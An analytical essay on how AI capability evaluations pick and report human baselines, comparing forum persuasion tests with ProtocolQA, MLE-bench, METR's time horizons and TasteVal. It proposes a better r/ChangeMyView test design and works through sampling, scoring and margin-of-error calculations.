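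One step in Linch's argument compares two forum percentiles that aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test, and the University of Zurich's system ranked at about the 98th on the live forum, which Linch takes as a sign that laboratory tests draw out less than a model's full ability. But OpenAI ranked replies, while the Zurich team ranked users, and the Zurich system posted the best of 16 drafts. These differences could account for the entire 20-point gap.

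Low response rates limit what AI can achieve, but they don't give human persuaders an advantage, since a voter who ignores a chatbot may ignore a volunteer too. Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, include the cost of reaching people and estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. On those figures, AI would make persuasion a quarter to a half cheaper, which is a useful saving for a campaign but a much smaller advantage than you might expect from the experiments alone.

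## How do other benchmarks choose their humans, and what can forum baselines borrow?

A persuasion test needs people both to write replies and to judge them. When a task has a checkable answer, evaluators can grade it with software or an answer key, so their main decision is which people to compare the model with. Four benchmarks outside persuasion chose those people in very different ways.

ProtocolQA tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Each question describes a lab protocol with a serious error and what happened when someone followed it, then asks for the fix. The research organization FutureHouse wrote it as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI converted 108 of the questions to a short-answer format, which is harder, and tested 19 scientists on them, all with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

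MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in 2024, reuses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a dataset. An AI agent attempts each contest, and its score determines where it would have placed on the human leaderboard.

METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, pays professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses those times to define a model's time horizon, which is how long professionals take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success. The fourth benchmark, *TasteVal*, tests how well models choose research experiments.

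| | ProtocolQA | MLE-bench | METR | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19 scientists with PhDs | Teams that had entered Kaggle contests | Software, machine-learning and security professionals, averaging about 5 years' experience | 24 AI research specialists |
| Pay | Not stated | Prizes or medals for the best teams | Paid, with bonuses for success and speed | $119 an hour |
| Time | Not stated | Often weeks or months | Up to 8 paid hours per task | Up to 120 hours, including 40 of computing on one chip |
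| Tools | Not stated | Their own, within each contest's rules | Same as the AI agents'; AI help on a few tasks only | An AI coder to run experiments; no AI help in designing them |
| Scoring | Share correct, as a median and a consensus | Automatic; place on the leaderboard | Automatic; time taken by those who succeed | Automatic; best attempt on each task |
| Contamination | Some risk, by OpenAI's own label | Contests and many winning solutions are public | Most tasks are private | Tasks are new and private |

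MLE-bench has the human baseline most similar to a forum baseline. Kaggle competitors, like Reddit users, did the task for their own reasons, and the evaluators collected the results afterwards. But the competitors knew how the contest would score them, often had something to win, and could submit repeatedly. A competitor who scored badly had failed at what the contest measured, whereas a Reddit user whose reply gets a 1 for persuasiveness may have been trying to amuse people rather than persuade them.

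Kaggle leaderboards contain casual entries, since anyone can upload one quick attempt and leave. OpenAI's main score for MLE-bench partly avoids this problem by counting how often the agent wins a medal, which Kaggle gives only to leading teams. But a medal doesn't correspond to a fixed percentile. Bronze goes to the top 40% in a contest with fewer than 250 teams and to the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more, so a bronze-winning agent may have beaten only 60% of the teams or as many as 90%. Many of the contests are also several years old, and the people in them lacked methods that the agent can now use.

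### Median, consensus or best

The median scientist answered 42% of the ProtocolQA questions correctly. OpenAI's system cards report the scientists' consensus score as either 54% or 57%. A model that scores 50% therefore beats the median scientist but not the consensus. At 55%, it would beat the consensus only if the 54% figure is used.

A group can beat its typical member because people make different mistakes. Suppose 8 of the 19 scientists find the error in a protocol, and the other 11 each suggest a different wrong fix. Only 42% of them are right, but a consensus based on the most common answer is correct.

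The median is the better comparison for judging whether a model could replace one scientist giving advice. The consensus is better if the model would replace a team whose members can check each other's work. Neither shows how the model compares with the best of the 19.

A percentile would be rough in any case, because each of the 19 people accounts for about five percentile points. If the 19 were a random sample of such scientists, even the median for all such scientists could plausibly lie anywhere between the sample's fifth-lowest and fifth-highest scores.

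*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task as its baseline. It had 24 experts for eight tasks, or three per task if each expert took one. The best of three randomly chosen people ranks, on average, at the 75th percentile of the group they came from, and the best of two at the 67th. Beating the best attempt is therefore a weaker result than it sounds, although the researchers chose strong people to begin with.

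The benchmark also shows that two measures of the same runs can imply very different rates of progress. Its main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing the expert and the model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours on the chip and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, and the figure for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The other measure compares final scores regardless of the computing used, and it has doubled only every 14.6 months.

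### What METR's hours mean

METR doesn't rank models among people. It uses people to measure the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who completed it, so one person who took an hour and another who took four give a length of two hours. Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so a model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon.

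OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the harder tasks because people also had to finish the old ones, which limited their length. METR (2026) had enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May that estimates above 16 hours from that collection are unreliable.

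These are hours of work by a capable newcomer. METR gave contractors real repair jobs from its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One job took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The AI agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratios applied to a 27-hour task, someone who knew the project could finish it in 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The gap on METR's benchmark tasks is probably smaller, because METR designs them to need little background knowledge.

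Forum baselines have a similar problem, because people differ in how well they know the forum. A regular on r/ChangeMyView knows which arguments have been made there many times, while a paid writer who has never visited it does not. There is no single right choice between them, but an evaluator should report which one the model was compared with.

### Counting the people who fail

Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at Kwa and colleagues' longer tasks succeeded. The researchers excluded failed attempts when calculating how long the tasks took humans, partly because the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to tasks they expected to pay more. They also calculated a time horizon for the contractors in the same way as for a model and got about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially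 low.

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that METR should use the failures anyway, because flawed data about human reliability are better than none. It defines a model's horizon by the longest tasks on which the model is at least as reliable as the contractors were. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's usual measure over the same period. The post is right that people often fail at long tasks, and a model shouldn't have to be more reliable than people to count as their equal. But if contractors gave up because another task paid better, the comparison partly reflects METR's pay scheme.

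METR drops failed human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since slow people often never finish. This makes models look weaker. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that accounting for these attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. Keeping every careless reply in a forum baseline makes models look stronger instead.

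Other errors may instead inflate METR's figures. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human times could cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the plausible range runs from no change to a 60% cut.

Human completion time is also an uneven guide to how difficult a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because of how people spent the time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading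 instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

### The price of recruiting people

An evaluator who recruits people knows who they are, but they may still not suit the task. Kwa and colleagues list insufficient expertise among the reasons their contractors failed. Nineteen biologists answering questions about many kinds of lab protocol will presumably face some methods they have never used. On r/AskDocs or r/ChangeMyView, by contrast, people choose which posts to answer, so a specialist can skip everything outside their field. Evaluators lose this advantage when they assign questions to recruits at random.

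Time limits can lower the human score too. For seven research tasks in METR's collection, people had eight hours to get the best result they could, and the average result became the standard for a model to match. Someone who needed two days for a good solution was scored only on what they had finished by then. People could also use AI tools on these tasks, which may have raised their scores.

*TasteVal* gave its experts far more time, and an average human attempt cost $9,123, including computing. At that rate, 24 attempts would cost about $219,000. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The researchers gave models and experts the same computing for experiments but not the same amount of money, and they think models could do much better with a budget as large as an expert's.

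The work required also limits how many tasks have any human data. METR's first collection used 2,529 hours of human work, and Kwa and colleagues still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. A commenter on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that METR's incomplete data took several researcher-years of effort and expects the difficulty to grow exponentially as tasks get longer.

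Paying people doesn't reliably get their full effort either, as OpenAI's HealthBench tests with physicians suggest. An evaluator who can afford both recruited people and a sample of forum replies should use each to check the other.

### What evaluators tell their readers

Evaluators who recruit people for a baseline could publish full records, but they often don't. In Kang and colleagues' audit of picture-question tests, 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a score without the number of people tested, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues stress that the studies may still have been careful, since the audit could only check what the reports included.

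Other reviews found similar gaps. Of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, only 17.1% chose any of their test items at random, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to analyze papers from two large AI conferences held between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, 24.6% reported paying them. Readers often know as little about how hard people in a laboratory tried as they do about Reddit users.

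McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard includes a checklist for reporting model evaluations. For a human baseline, they ask for details about the participants, their working conditions, their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison. When people grade the answers, the report should describe the graders, their procedure and how often they agreed. It should also include a sample question with a response, and state what results would have shown that the model had or lacked the capability.

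McCaslin and colleagues consider the STREAM checklist easy to extend beyond chemistry and biology, and most of it suits a forum baseline well. The evaluator can report a sampling rule instead of a recruitment method, and can measure how the replies differ in length. The checklist also covers how evaluators got people to perform well, and the evaluator would have to admit that nobody asked the forum writers to try hard. That admission would satisfy STREAM, which covers the quality of the reporting and not of the test, so a weak baseline can pass if it is fully described.

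*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) instead collects much of the information automatically from existing sources. Its framework, based on 52 earlier papers, covers five stages of an evaluation: design, preparation, execution, later upkeep and publication. Baselines and contamination belong to preparation, so evaluators should settle them before they see any results. No field is compulsory, because the researchers think long forms discourage people from reporting at all.

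The researchers applied the system to 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organizations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. These findings are a good reason to be wary of OpenAI's ChangeMyView scores, which nobody outside the company can reproduce without the posts, the human replies and the rubric.

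### A better forum test

A better test would start with a written sampling rule. For example, an evaluator could choose 300 threads at random from all r/ChangeMyView threads that were posted in two stated periods and have at least five top-level replies, then publish how many threads the rule excluded and why. From each thread, they could pick one commenter at random and use that person's first top-level reply. They should fix the rule before testing any model, so that they can't adjust it to get a more striking result.

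The highest-voted reply in each thread would form a second baseline, scored separately. Votes are a flawed guide to quality, but every thread has them, whereas most threads have no delta. Raters could pick the best reply instead, but the same ratings shouldn't also be used to score it, because a reply chosen partly due to one rater's generosity would keep that advantage in the final comparison. A separate panel of raters would avoid this.

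The model would write two replies to each post, one at its usual length and one at the length of the human reply it faces. The results, invented here, might look like this:

| Human replies | Model at its usual length | Model at matched length |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 82% | 70% |
| Highest-voted | 67% | 54% |

The 82% is more useful to someone planning for AI-written spam, because a spammer has no reason to keep replies short. To find out whether the model argues better than the forum's favourite commenters at equal length, a reader would use the 54%, which is close to an even contest. A single published percentile could be any of these four figures.

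Half of the threads should date from after the model's training data ended, and an older model should also answer all of the threads. This would help separate the effect of the model's memory of old threads from changes in the human replies. Raters should see the replies in random order without being told which are AI-written. In *TasteVal*, the AI coder that ran the experiments was similarly not told whether it was working for a person or a model.

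Three paid writers would then answer each of 100 posts chosen at random from the same 300, with bonuses based on the raters' scores. If each reply took half an hour at $30 an hour, the 300 replies would cost $4,500 before bonuses, about half the cost of one human attempt in *TasteVal*. The evaluator would know who wrote each reply, how long it took and which tools the writer had.

These replies would link the two kinds of baseline. Suppose paid writers beat random forum replies 70% of the time, and the model beats random forum replies 82% of the time. If reply quality in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread, the paid writers are 0.52 units above the forum and the model is 0.92 units above it, where a unit is the standard deviation of the difference between two replies. The model is then 0.39 units above the paid writers (calculated before rounding), so it should beat them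 about 65% of the time.

The evaluator can check that prediction, because the same raters will have compared the model with the paid writers directly. If the model wins about 65% of those comparisons, forum scores can substitute for a comparison with paid writers on the other 200 posts, and perhaps on later posts. If it wins only 55%, the forum score exaggerates the model's lead over people who are trying, and the evaluator knows roughly by how much.

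Paid writers should also work under the same conditions as the model. In a side experiment on four tasks, *TasteVal* hid the scoring rule from Claude Opus 5.0, and the model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That would turn a narrow lead over the experts into a clear loss, but the experts could see their scores, so the second figure isn't a fair comparison. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

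Besides a percentile, the evaluator could report a score based on METR's method. They would use the human replies to sort posts by difficulty, then report how often the model gets a 4 or 5 on posts where most people did and on posts where almost nobody did. A model that scores well only on easy posts is useful in a different way from one that finds good arguments when nobody in the thread did.

### How much do 3,000 ratings tell you?

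The margin of error on a score of 82% depends on how the ratings are spread over posts. With 3,000 independent comparisons, the 95% margin would be 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 3,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. But evaluators usually collect several ratings for each post, and these are not independent. If the model makes a strong argument on a post about shoes, it will tend to win most of the comparisons on that post.

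Suppose the 3,000 ratings are judgments of model and human replies to 300 posts, with 10 ratings per post, and that two ratings of the same post have a correlation of 0.2. The number of independent ratings that would carry the same information is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 3,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 1,070

Here n is the total number of ratings, m the number per post and ρ the correlation. The margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The table shows what happens if the evaluator changes the number of posts or pays for more ratings.

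| Posts | Ratings per post | Total ratings | Equivalent independent ratings | Margin on 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1.4 points |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,070 | 2.3 points |
| 300 | 20 | 6,000 | 1,250 | 2.1 points |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 2,140 | 1.6 points |

Doubling the ratings on the same 300 posts hardly narrows the margin, and no number of extra ratings could bring it below 1.9 points. Adding posts narrows it much more. Another 300 forum posts with human replies cost almost nothing to collect, while *TasteVal* had to build each of its eight tasks and pay experts to attempt it. Its 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, largely because it has so few tasks.

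Raters also make scores correlated, because a harsh rater is harsh on every post. METR and *TasteVal* account for such layers of correlation by resampling. They draw a new set of tasks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, then draw attempts within each task and recalculate the result. They repeat this at least 1,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. A forum evaluator could do the same with posts, replies and raters.

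Comparisons between models are usually more precise than this if all the models answer the same posts. A sample of unusually hard posts lowers every model's score, so much of the error cancels out. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in METR's trend than in any one model's time horizon.

The strongest of the *TasteVal* experts began by measuring how much the results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. An evaluator could do a similar check by having one model answer all the posts twice and having new raters score the second set. If OpenAI had done this, readers would know whether GPT-3.5's fall from 50 to 38 between rounds was unusual.

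None of these calculations includes the error from choosing unrepresentative people, which can be much larger. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in METR's human times, the confidence intervals for models' horizons widened by only 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would more than double or fall by more than half. In the invented forum results above, switching from random to highest-voted replies moved the model's score by 15 points, more than six times the margin of error.
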